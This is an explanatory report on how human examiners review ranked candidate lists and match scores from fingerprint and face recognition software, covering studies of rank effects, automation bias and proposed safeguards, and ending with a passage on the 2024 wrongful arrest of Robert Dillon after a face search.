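For *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) gave 23 examiners lists from an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) as part of their normal casework. AFIS is the kind of software that had picked out Mayfield. The journal version, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012), reports 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons, an average of 160 lists per examiner and 15 candidates per list.

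Some of the lists contained the true match. The researchers placed it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

In ordinary casework, the effects of rank and similarity are hard to separate. Most identifications from a search involve the top candidate, but examiners may accept that candidate more often than the tenth because it fits better. In the experiment, a matching print was just as similar to the probe at the bottom of the list as at the top. If, over enough lists, examiners recognised matching prints more often in some positions than in others, the position must have made the difference.

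This reasoning is less secure for wrong identifications, because the researchers moved the matching print. If they left the other candidates in the computer's order, the wrong print nearest the top was usually also the most similar one, so similarity could have caused some of the errors near the top.

### Missed matches, wrong identifications and scores

An examiner can miss a true match by deciding that the prints come from different fingers (a false exclusion) or that she cannot tell (a false inconclusive). The true match's position in the list affected both kinds of mistake, especially when comparisons were short.

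The wrong identifications are more relevant to wrongful arrests. The most informative ones came from lists with the true match further down. In those cases, the examiner named the wrong person even though the right print was on the list, so a failed search can't explain the mistake.

The scores of the matching prints had no detectable effect. Examiners may have learned to ignore fingerprint scores, which often have no obvious meaning, whereas anyone can see which candidate is first. The result may therefore not apply to a face search that displays "Match 96.03%". The result also concerns the scores of true matches, so it is weaker evidence on whether a high score beside a wrong print would mislead anyone.

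### Less attention lower down or a lower standard at the top

Two habits could explain these results. Examiners may spend less time on candidates low on the list, where they seldom find a match. They may also demand less proof to accept the first candidate than to accept the others.

Reduced attention would explain why position affected missed matches. An examiner hurrying past the fourteenth print could overlook details she would have noticed in the first, and the link with short comparison times is consistent with this. But a comparison can also be short because the examiner has made up her mind and stopped looking.

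A lower standard of proof for the top candidates explains the wrong identifications more naturally than closer attention does. If examiners only looked harder at those candidates, they should make fewer mistakes about them. But reduced attention to the lower candidates could still produce the same pattern, because an examiner who barely glances at them will reject nearly all of them and so rarely identify one wrongly. If examiners spent equal time on the first candidate and an equally similar tenth, but still wrongly identified the first more often, a lower standard would be the better explanation.

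Examiners may also stop before the end of the list, as Green did. Stopping at a wrong print has little effect by itself on where errors fall in the list. An examiner who has a one in 500 chance of accepting each wrong print, and stops when she accepts one, will still reach the fifteenth print on a culprit-absent list 97% of the time. She will wrongly accept that print almost as often as the first. Stopping at a true match has a larger effect, because an examiner who finds it near the top never considers the candidates below. Wrong identifications on culprit-absent lists are therefore the better test of whether examiners favour the top.

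### How far the results can be trusted

The experiment's finding about missed matches is firmer than its finding about false identifications, because missed matches are more common and the researchers directly controlled the position of the matching print. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) cites an earlier FBI study in which examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of matching prints but wrongly identified only 0.1% of non-matching ones. At a rate of 0.1%, the experiment's 55,200 comparisons would produce about 55 false identifications, or two or three for each of the 23 examiners, so one careless examiner could account for many of them.

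Using normal casework also made the results more realistic. Examiners who know they are being tested may check every candidate more carefully, which would make the effect of position look smaller.

In *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training*, Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022) tested examiners on close non-matches and told them the subject of the study. Between 40 and 47 examiners judged each pair of prints. The examiners made very few false identifications, but Eldridge and colleagues warn that they may have made fewer because they were on guard.

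### Errors on close non-matches without a ranked list

Examiners can make many mistakes on close non-matches even without a ranking to sway them. *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)* (Koehler and Liu, 2020) used a mandatory online test that gave 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies five days to answer. The test included two pairs of prints from different people. The examiners saw eight points that agreed and then one that did not.

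Of the answers counted, 17 of 107 wrongly identified the first pair and 27 of 96 wrongly identified the second. The combined rate was 21.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.2% to 28.0%. Comments from the examiners who made these mistakes suggest that they often noticed no important difference. A smaller share saw differences but dismissed them as flaws in the print, as the FBI examiners had done with Mayfield's.

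In keeping with Chinese practice, the instructions discouraged examiners from answering "inconclusive", so some who would otherwise have given that answer may have guessed. But Eldridge and colleagues point out that one of the pairs had also misled examiners in two earlier studies, by Neumann and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues.

| Test | False identifications |
|---|---|
| Neumann and colleagues, reused pair | 11 of 124 (8.9%) |
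| Liu and colleagues, reused pair | 3 of 29 (10.3%) |
| Koehler and Liu, reused pair | 17 of 107 (15.9%) |
| Koehler and Liu, new pair | 27 of 96 (28.1%) |

A much larger study found far fewer errors. Hicklin and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested 156 examiners on prints that the FBI's current database system had returned. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 11,394 responses to pairs from different people. Only 0.2% were false identifications, and one examiner made most of them. No two examiners made the same false identification, which is encouraging for independent verification. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger database had raised the false identification rate above the earlier FBI study's.

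These results are compatible because most wrong candidates do not closely resemble the searched print. Eldridge and colleagues built a library of look-alikes by running prints from about 100 volunteers through several police databases and keeping two wrong candidates from each search. They drew 467 cases at random and agreed that only 35 were good close non-matches. Koehler and Liu's 21.7% therefore estimates the risk once a very close look-alike has appeared, while the 0.2% is an average over easier and harder pairs.

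Even 0.2% can add up over a long list. If it applied independently to each of 20 wrong candidates, the chance of at least one false identification would be

1 − 0.998^20 ≈ 3.9%.

This is probably too high for most examiners, because one person made most of the errors and candidates further down a list tend to be less similar.

Koehler and Liu did not show anyone a ranked list, so deference to rank can't explain their results. Dror and Wertheim's experiment suggests that the ranking adds a risk, but subtracting one study's error rate from the other's would not show how large that risk is.

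### The case for shuffling the list

SWGFAST, a working group that wrote guidelines for American fingerprint examiners, states in its *Position Statement on the Role of AFIS Ranks and Scores* (2011) that the computer's ranks and scores have no role in forming conclusions.

A rule like this may not be enough, because people are poor at noticing what has influenced them. In a review of fingerprint science, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017) concludes that examiners can't reliably correct for such influences through honesty or effort, and recommends keeping unnecessary information from them. Examiners can't defer to the computer's ranking if they don't know which candidate it ranked first.

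Gibb and Riemen report that the Dutch national police, where Riemen manages the fingerprint system, were considering removing the scores and shuffling the candidates. Gibb and Riemen worry that if 95% of matches are ranked first, examiners will pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. They say the score can also influence judgments, although Dror and Wertheim found an effect only for position.

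Shuffling the list could reduce false identifications even if examiners still favoured the first candidate. That candidate would be a random person from the list, who would usually resemble the probe less than the computer's top choice and so be easier to reject.

### The case for keeping the ranking

The strongest objection is that rank carries information, so it is sensible to demand less proof for the first candidate. Suppose that half of the lists contain the culprit, that 95% of those rank him first, and that the other 5% are spread evenly over the remaining 19 places. Before anyone compares the prints, the first candidate has a 47.5% chance of being the culprit, and each of the others has a chance of about 0.13%. An examiner would need evidence nearly 700 times stronger for the tenth candidate than for the first to be equally sure of both.

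That calculation works only if the evidence from the comparison is separate from the evidence behind the ranking. The two often overlap because both rest partly on the same ridge points, which the examiner may then count twice, as in the Mayfield case. An examiner could in principle allow for the overlap, but AAAS points out that the companies keep their methods secret and the systems are not designed to measure how strongly a print supports a match.

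The ranking may also be less reliable than in the example. In a 2010 test that AAAS describes, the best system ranked the correct finger first for only 66.7% of 1,114 crime-scene prints when searching a database of 100,000. Newer systems do better, but real prints can still be difficult. CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, reports on a programme in which the Houston crime laboratory slipped 376 test prints into ordinary casework. The correct source was among the top ten candidates 41.7% of the time.

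Ranking also saves time. With the figures in the example, an examiner who stops when she finds the culprit needs an average of 1.5 comparisons on a ranked list that contains him, and 10.5 on a shuffled one. If the list doesn't contain him, she needs 20 either way. If half the lists contain the culprit, shuffling raises the average from about 10.8 comparisons to 15.3, an increase of 42%. If only a fifth contain him, the increase is 11%, so shuffling adds less work when fewer lists contain the culprit. A laboratory that already requires examiners to compare every candidate would need no extra comparisons.

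A more serious drawback is that shuffling could cause examiners to miss more culprits. Ranking usually places the true match at the top, where even a hurried examiner will look at it properly. Shuffling would often move it down the list, where she may pay less attention.

Dror and Wertheim's results can't show whether this would happen. Their examiners were used to computer-ranked lists and had learned that matches are usually near the top. Examiners who knew that the order was random would have no reason to neglect the bottom, although they might still tire or hurry before reaching it.

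A laboratory could give the first examiner the ranked list to save time, then give a second examiner the same candidates in random order to check the ranking's influence. The second examiner would need to review all the candidates, because examining only the chosen one can't reveal a better match elsewhere on the list.

### Other safeguards and the missing test

The Dutch police already use other safeguards. Examiners see no names on the candidate list and must analyse the crime-scene print before they see any candidate's print. When an examiner reports a match, two others compare the chosen pair independently, and if they disagree, three more can examine it. The checkers don't work from the ranked list, so the ranking can affect them only through the first examiner's choice. But they receive prints only after an examiner has reported a match, so they can guess the first examiner's conclusion.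 The FBI makes this harder to guess by giving checkers a mixture of matches, exclusions and inconclusive results.

The Dutch system also protects against missed matches. If an examiner finds no match, she marks the print's features again and repeats the search. If that fails too, a different examiner tries. A true match that the first examiner overlooked at the bottom of one list may be higher on the next.

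Gibb and Riemen said in 2023 that shuffling candidate lists needed more research. In 2025, OSAC, the American body that develops forensic standards, still listed the effects of contextual information on fingerprint examiners as a research need. A laboratory could test shuffling by inserting prints from known people into its casework and randomly assigning examiners to ranked or shuffled lists. It would have to count both missed matches and false identifications, since shuffling could reduce one and increase the other.

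Such a test would need to include close non-matches. If ordinary comparisons produced false identifications 0.2% of the time, the laboratory would need roughly 23,000 comparisons with shuffling and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting that shuffling had halved the rate. With pairs that misled examiners 20% of the time, it would need only about 200 of each. The library that Eldridge and colleagues built for training and research could supply some of those pairs.

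## Face-matching experiments: choosing from a list and seeing the computer's score

Most people are poor at matching strangers' faces, though nearly everyone feels able to do it without training. People often choose the wrong person from a list of look-alikes. Seeing a computer's result changes their answers but doesn't make them as accurate as the computer.

### Eight faces in random order

Australia's passport office uses face search software to catch people who apply under a false name. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people choose from that software's lists. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar strangers. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar stranger with an older photograph of the applicant. They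 shuffled the faces and showed no scores, so people's mistakes came from the look-alikes, not the computer's ranking.

In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each. They gave the right answer for 45% of the lists with adult applicants, 41% of those with adolescents and 39% of those with children. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports that, in this experiment, people found the right photograph 45% of the time when the applicant was on the list. When the applicant was absent, they correctly chose nobody 45% of the time, so they picked an innocent person from about 55% of these lists. That is above 40%, the higher of the two invented error rates in the earlier example of 1,000 searches.

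The second experiment compared untrained people with two groups of passport staff. Everyone had 18 seconds per list.

| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist face examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "nobody" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the public or the passport officers, but would never have caught a fraudster.

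The passport officers checked about 60 lists a day and had worked in the office for eight years on average, yet they did no better than the public. Among both officers and examiners, those with more years in the job were no more accurate than newer staff. Practice may not help much if officers seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong. Individuals differed far more than these groups did, with staff scores ranging from 20% to 85%.

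The specialist examiners did better because they chose the wrong person less often. When the applicant was not on the list, their error rate was about 25 percentage points below that of the other groups. If the untrained group's rate was close to 55%, the examiners still picked an innocent person from roughly three in ten of these lists. When the applicant was on the list, they wrongly answered "nobody" as often as the other groups did. They seem to be better at noticing that two similar faces differ.

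Training may not be why the examiners did better. The passport office had no formal test for choosing examiners, but people who were good at the work may have been more likely to stay in it. The examiners also had more training, feedback and discussion with colleagues, and White and colleagues could not separate these explanations. With only seven examiners, the size of their advantage is uncertain. The time limit may have reduced their accuracy, since other studies have found that examiners' expertise shows most when they can look for longer. The limit does not explain the untrained people's errors, because the students in the first experiment had no time limit for each list and did no better.

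### Why the look-alikes were so convincing

In an older experiment by Bruce and colleagues, people looked for a face among ten photographs and were wrong 30% of the time. The pictures of each person were taken on the same day, whereas the two passport photographs of an adult applicant were taken nearly ten years apart. Ageing makes the right person harder to recognise, but it can't explain why people also did so badly when that person was not on the list. White and colleagues suggest that software searching a huge database finds closer lookalikes than researchers can find by hand in a small collection.

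Another of their results fits this explanation. People were slightly more accurate with non-white applicants (52.3%) than with white applicants (48.1%), although people usually find faces of other ethnicities harder to tell apart. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more potential look-alikes to choose from when searching for a white applicant. The researchers had not planned this comparison and offer the explanation only as a possibility.

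These errors greatly reduce the value of an accurate search. In a NIST test with police photographs, the same software put the right person among its top eight candidates about 90% of the time. If a reviewer then recognises him on 45% of those lists, the search and the reviewer together find him only about 40% of the time.

The experiment does not give an error rate for police work, partly because half of its lists contained the right person, and people tend to drift towards whichever answer is usually right. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, describe a study in which people checked whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They missed 25% of the pairs that showed different people when half the pairs were of this kind, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. By the same logic, a passport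 officer may reject nearly every suggested match, since by one estimate only about one application in 400 is fraudulent. This would protect innocent people but miss more fraud. A detective whose searches usually succeed could instead accept look-alikes more readily.

### Lists of a hundred

A longer list is more likely to include the culprit, but it also gives the reviewer more wrong people to reject. In *Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) varied the length of the list for inexperienced and experienced reviewers. With 100 faces, both groups chose more wrong people, found fewer of the right ones, and were slower and less confident.

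The response times suggest how this happens. Reviewers who found the right face generally did so quickly. When the search failed, they tended to guess, and many of the guesses were wrong. An agency could therefore treat an identification as doubtful if the reviewer made it only after a long search. Reviewers can easily search for a long time when using the New York police's lists, which contain 200 or more candidates.

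A supervisor deciding how long a list should be therefore can't rely only on how often the software includes the culprit. Lengthening the list from 20 faces to 100 may add the culprit in a few more searches, but the reviewer may still fail to recognise him, and she may also overlook culprits she would have found on the shorter list.

### Scores of 98, 90 and 84

Many systems show a score beside each candidate. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka tested whether the score influences which candidate people choose. They recruited 149 American adults online and asked them to act as face examiners. Each person saw a security-camera image of an armed robber and photos of three candidates. The researchers had found these men, who were presumably innocent, by searching the web for similar faces.

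The researchers randomly assigned the three candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. People rated how similar each candidate was to the robber, from 1 to 7, and then identified one of the three or nobody. If the scores had no influence, candidates should have received about the same ratings and been chosen about equally often at each score.

| Score shown | Average similarity rating | Share of the 110 people who named someone |
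|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The ratings followed the scores. Stewart and Kukucka had also predicted that people would most often accuse the man with the highest score, but they found no sign of this. Thirty-eight people chose the man with a score of 98, 35 chose the man with 90 and 37 chose the man with 84.

With only 110 choices, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. At 95% confidence, the true share of choices going to the top score could be anywhere from 26% to 43%. The experiment is still good evidence against a very strong effect, such as half of all choices going to the man with the score of 98.

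Some people may also have moved their ratings towards the number on the screen without seeing the faces any differently, because the instructions explained that a higher score meant the computer had found the face more similar, and the next task was to rate similarity. The man with the score of 98 always came first, so his higher rating could also be due to his position. Real lists also put the highest score at the top, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the position.

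The scores may also have made people more willing to choose someone. In this task 74% accused one of three innocent men. Three scores above 80 might have suggested that the robber was among them. Nobody did the same task without scores, so the experiment can't show whether fewer people would have accused someone without them. When the culprit isn't on the list, an agency needs the reviewer to choose nobody, so whether she chooses someone matters much more than which innocent person she chooses.

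### A criminal record beside the face

The same people also did a task with different faces, in which each candidate had a description instead of a score. The researchers again assigned these at random. One candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes before, another had already been in prison at the time of the robbery, and the third had served in the US Coast Guard. This time 57% of people accused someone. Of those, 51.2% chose the man with the record of similar crimes and 22.6% chose the Coast Guard veteran.

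This is contextual bias, in which information from outside the comparison influences the result. It is not automation bias, because the criminal record did not come from the computer's comparison of the faces. It is still a risk in computer searches because many systems show such details beside each candidate.

The man who had been in prison during the robbery, and so could not have committed it, received 26.2% of the choices. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some people noticed the word "incarcerated" but not the dates. Many participants were evidently not reading carefully, because only 21 of the 149 passed the attention check the researchers had planned to use. They kept everyone in the analysis.

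The criminal record may have influenced choices more than the scores did because a story is more persuasive than a number. But the robber and candidates in the record task were Black men, while those in the score task were white, and most participants were white. If they found the Black faces harder to compare, they may have relied more on the other information. Pilot participants had also judged the candidates in the record task less similar to the robber, which could explain why fewer people accused anyone in that task.

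In Dror and Wertheim's fingerprint experiment, too, scores had no detectable effect on decisions, although a candidate's position in the list did. Neither study rules out an influence of scores, particularly on untrained reviewers comparing closer look-alikes, but the two studies give little support to the common assumption that a reviewer will simply choose the candidate with the highest score.

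### When the computer says "same person"

Some systems compare two photographs and give a verdict, rather than a score that the reviewer must interpret. Airport passport gates do this, with an officer supervising. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper and analysed the answers of 343. Some people saw no verdicts. Others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and the researchers told some of them that the labels came from a computer and the rest that they came from a human.

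Each pair had the "same" label for half of these volunteers and the "different" label for the other half, so the labels were right only half the time and could not make people more accurate overall.

To see how the labels influenced people, the researchers separated the ability to tell faces apart from the amount of similarity people required before answering "same". If H is the share of same-person pairs that people call the same, F is the share of different-person pairs that they call the same, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

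d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

A higher d′ means that people are better at telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs. A lower c means that they need less similarity to answer "same".

| Label | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |

Volunteers wrongly judged two different people to be the same person 25% of the time when the label was "same" and 17% when it was "different". The differences in sensitivity (d′) were within the margin of error, but the change in response criterion (c) between the two labels was not. The volunteers apparently compared the faces about as well as before but accepted a weaker resemblance when the label was "same".

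The fingerprint experiment left open whether examiners looked less carefully at candidates lower down the list or demanded less proof for those at the top. In this experiment, a lower standard of proof fits the results better than reduced attention. However, the volunteers had only one pair to look at and no time limit. A reviewer with a hundred candidates may well look less carefully and also demand less proof.

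Labels from a human had almost the same effect as labels from a computer. Changing the label from "different" to "same" raised false matches by 8.3 points when volunteers thought it came from a human and by 8.7 when they thought it came from a computer. The effects were similar even though more volunteers had said they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than computers' (8%), so special faith in machines does not explain the result. Some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to an earlier opinion. If so, hiding the computer's verdict will not be enough when a reviewer can still see a colleague's, which is a reason to use blind verification as well.

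### Better than before, but worse than the computer

Carragher and Hancock used more accurate verdicts to test whether people could benefit from them. Their participants, recruited online, judged 84 pairs of photographs alone and another 84 with a computer's verdict. The researchers based the verdicts on a real face recognition program. The program made no mistakes on these photographs, so they added some, mostly on the pairs that were hardest for the program. Between 38 and 53 people used each version of the aid.

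| The aid | Aid alone | People before | People with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Accuracy disclosed | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Accuracy disclosed | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Accuracy not disclosed | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong only on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
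| Wrong only on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Every accurate aid helped, and control groups without one did not improve. But with each of these aids, people were less accurate on average than if they had copied its answers. Neither adding a similarity score nor telling people how accurate the aid was made a significant difference to their accuracy.

The aid that was right only 54.8% of the time did no measurable harm, even when people did not know how inaccurate it was. They evidently did not accept all of its answers, perhaps because they noticed errors on pairs they could judge easily themselves and gave the aid less weight.

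Carragher and Hancock expected people to outperform the aid that made mistakes only on easy pairs, because participants working alone had judged each of those pairs correctly at least 89% of the time. But they still followed some of the aid's wrong verdicts, and overruled enough of its correct ones that they were less accurate than the aid.

### Whether this is automation bias or distrust

Carragher and Hancock's participants sometimes made commission errors, following a wrong verdict against visible evidence. But most of their errors came from overruling correct verdicts, which looks more like distrust. The 97.6% accurate aid gave two wrong verdicts in 84 pairs. People who used it without a score made about 14 mistakes on average, so at least 12 of those were on pairs where the aid was right.

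That does not mean automation bias was weak, because the aid gave people few opportunities to follow a wrong verdict. When the aid wrongly labelled two different people as the same person, accuracy on those pairs fell by about 15 points, compared with about 3 in the group without an aid. A false match like this could implicate an innocent person. The estimate is rough because it comes from only two pairs of photographs.

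A simple formula shows why it is so hard for people to improve on a very accurate aid. Let a be the share of its verdicts that are right, o the share of right verdicts that people overrule, and f the share of wrong verdicts that they follow. Their error rate with the aid is

a × o + (1 − a) × f.

The aid's own error rate is 1 − a, so people do better than the aid only if

a × o < (1 − a) × (1 − f).

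To be more accurate than a 97.6% accurate aid working alone, even people who caught all its errors would have to overrule fewer than one in 40 of its correct verdicts. Carragher and Hancock's participants overruled about one in seven.

Mueller and colleagues used real verdicts from a program that was right on all 160 pairs of faces in their experiment, and told people that it had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. The 110 participants, all from London, judged each pair first without the program's verdict and then with it. They did better with it, but nobody got a perfect score. Since the program was always right, every remaining mistake went against its advice, so this experiment can show people overruling correct advice, but not automation bias.

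People who overrule the computer may not distrust it. Mueller and colleagues gave half of their participants a questionnaire about trust in AI, and the answers did not predict how much people improved with the computer's help. People and the program also differed about which faces were alike, and their similarity ratings of same-person pairs had a correlation of only about 0.5. Someone can trust the software in general and still overrule it when two photographs look to her like different people.

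The pair experiments therefore support both explanations. Which error matters more depends on the task. At an airport gate with very accurate software, an officer who overrules it will usually be wrong. When the culprit is not on a candidate list, the correct response is to reject every candidate. So people's reluctance to follow correct results at a gate does not reduce the concern about a detective choosing from a list of look-alikes.

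### Bad advice on hard photographs

Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, tested what happens when the computer is usually wrong. Participants judged 30 pairs of faces. After judging each pair, they saw the computer's advice and its similarity score, and could change their answer. The researchers ran the experiment with pairs of ordinary difficulty and again with harder ones.

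| Pairs | Computer's accuracy | People before the advice | People after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 71% | 80% |
| Ordinary | 50% | 69% | 66% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 64% | 61% |
| Hard | 95% | 58% | 65% |
| Hard | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| Hard | 5% | 54% | 38% |

People mostly resisted the computer that was wrong 95% of the time when the pairs were ordinary, but on hard pairs it reduced their accuracy by 16 points, more than twice what the accurate computer added. People with hard pairs rated the accurate and inaccurate computers about equally useful, so they apparently could not tell which one they had.

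Of these pair tests, this experiment is the closest to reviewing a culprit-absent list, where every candidate is wrong and a blurred probe makes the comparison hard. However, no agency would buy software that was wrong 95% of the time, and a list does not tell the reviewer that any particular candidate is the culprit. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Judging before seeing the score

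Stewart and Kukucka propose that reviewers record a decision before they see any scores. The idea comes from linear sequential unmasking, a procedure for deciding what an examiner should see and when. In the expanded version they recommend, examiners never receive irrelevant information, such as a candidate's criminal record. They receive as late as possible any relevant information that could sway them, and document any change it causes. A reviewer could change her mind after seeing a score of 98, but her earlier decision would be on record.

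The results from Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues show the limits of this remedy. Their participants all answered before seeing the advice, yet on hard pairs the bad computer's advice still misled them. No group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show whether answering first made people more resistant. A more certain benefit of answering first is that a supervisor can count how often the score changed a reviewer's answer and, in cases where the truth later emerged, check whether the changes were improvements.

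An agency could also keep the reviewer's judgment separate from the computer's and combine the two mathematically. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports that one examiner's answers combined with the best algorithm's gave perfect accuracy on a test, better than either achieved alone. Carragher and Hancock suggest this approach because the computer can't sway a person who never sees its answer. It would work less well after a database search, because adding the computer's score to the reviewer's judgment could count the same resemblance twice, as in the Mayfield case.

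Mueller and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, that users should always see the similarity score. In their experiment, people who saw only the computer's verdict became more inclined to answer "same", because nine in ten pairs were matches. They were also too confident about borderline pairs. People who also saw the score adjusted their confidence to it and shifted less towards "same", but they were no more accurate overall.

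The two recommendations suit different tasks. Mueller and colleagues compared showing a program's score with showing only its verdict. Their program was always right, and they had rescaled its scores so that 0.5 divided "same" from "different". In a criminal search without a threshold, a reviewer may see a score of 93 with no explanation of the scale. Hiding that score until she has made her own comparison loses little, because the computer has already used it to select the candidate.

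### One candidate at a time

A reviewer who sees all the candidates together may choose whichever looks most like the probe, even if the resemblance is weak. Stewart and Kukucka suggest showing the faces one at a time and reminding the reviewer that the culprit may not be among them. Both ideas come from eyewitness research. Howard and colleagues cite a simulated police line-up in which people who saw the faces one after another required a stronger resemblance than people who saw them together.

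A stricter standard should prevent some wrong identifications, but it may also make reviewers miss more culprits. It also does not make a look-alike any less similar. When Argueta and colleagues showed students faces one at a time, the students still picked the top-ranked stranger from the largest gallery in about 20% of trials. The order of the faces could also still influence the result unless the agency shuffled them and required reviewers to look at every one before deciding.

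White and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers by testing them on realistic lists. Their results favor this over waiting for staff to gain experience, because scores varied widely between individuals and years in the job made no difference. A passport office or police force could use the same tests to check whether its training worked.

### Faces of people who could not have done it

In a properly run identity parade, the police know that everyone except the suspect is innocent, so they can tell when a witness has wrongly picked one of the others. But every face on a candidate list is a possible suspect, so nothing on the list reveals the error if a reviewer chooses an innocent person. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding similar-looking people who are known to be innocent, such as people who died before the crime.

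An agency could estimate how often its reviewers choose wrongly by adding known-innocent faces to the candidate lists. Suppose each list has 15 faces from the search and five known-innocent faces that are just as similar to the probe. When reviewers pick an innocent person, they will pick one of the five about a quarter of the time. If they choose a known-innocent face in 2% of searches, they are probably choosing an innocent person from the other 15 in about 6%.

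The estimate will be too low if the added faces are easier to reject than those the software normally returns. An agency could reduce this problem by keeping old photographs of dead people in the gallery and letting the software return them in the ordinary way. It would need to hide any names or dates that would let reviewers recognize these photographs.

White and colleagues suggest a complementary test, inserting known matches into real lists to measure how often reviewers miss the right person. An agency would need both tests, because a reviewer who never chooses anyone would also never choose a known-innocent face. Even with both, most wrong choices in the example would be among the 15 faces from the search, and the tests would not show which of those people were innocent.

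## The arrest of Robert Dillon: a "93% match" and a photo array built on it

In August 2024, a sheriff's deputy in Fort Myers, Florida, arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crab fisherman, on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's. The restaurant was in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away, and Dillon says he had never visited the town. A face search had returned his photograph, and a witness had then picked him from a set of six photos. Prosecutors dropped the charges two months later.

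Most of the details come from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and its partners filed for Dillon in July 2026. A complaint gives one side's account, and no trial has tested this one. Parts of it quote police records, such as the investigator's notes and the warrant application. Other parts are labelled "upon information and belief", which means that Dillon's lawyers think they are true but can't yet prove them. Video in News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026) confirms that the arrest happened.

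### From a photographed screen to an arrest

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in the restaurant repeatedly asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. The next morning an officer found him on the security footage and took two pictures with a phone, apparently of the screen playing the footage. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

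The restaurant manager told the investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the man was a regular customer. O'Connell searched local booking photographs and the county's sex offender register, found no suspect, and then sent a bulletin to neighbouring agencies. Dillon's lawyers believe it contained the phone pictures, although O'Connell could have sent the footage.

James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran a face search. The original complaint, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), alleged that he used FACES, a system that the Pinellas County sheriff runs for police across Florida. FACES held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driving licence photographs. The amended complaint still describes FACES but no longer identifies it as the system Walters used, so the number of images he searched is uncertain.

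Walters emailed O'Connell on 15 December. According to O'Connell's notes, the photographs had "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. O'Connell called Dillon that afternoon. Dillon remembers O'Connell saying that he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose.

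In January another officer showed the manager photographs of Dillon and five other men. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. Two days later, an analyst reported that licence-plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

O'Connell's file has no further entries until 31 July 2024, when he applied for an arrest warrant. He cited the 93% match and the manager's choice. Dillon's lawyers allege that he left out the plate results, the phone call, the 300-mile distance and the manager's remark that the man was a regular. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

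Dillon spent a night in custody. To get out, he paid $1,500 and pledged the title to his truck. His mugshot stayed on a county website until a television reporter intervened, and it took nearly a year to clear the arrest from his record.

The Jacksonville Beach police declined to discuss the case beyond saying that prosecutors alone decide whether to pursue a warrant. But the prosecutors and the judge depended on O'Connell for the facts. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, has said he would probably throw out of his office anyone who offered a face search result as probable cause, the level of evidence US police need for an arrest. His rule is sound for officers who receive a result, but it does not address how his own sergeant described this one.

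The Pinellas sheriff was a defendant only in the original version of the lawsuit. His office told Good Morning America that the claim it had failed to train officers was "patently false". The office says only the officer who decided there was probable cause is liable, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026).

### What the investigator did not receive

O'Connell apparently received one name and one number. Dillon's lawyers believe Walters did not tell him how many candidates the search had returned, what the others had scored or how poor the probe image was. They also believe the email had no warning that the result was only a lead.

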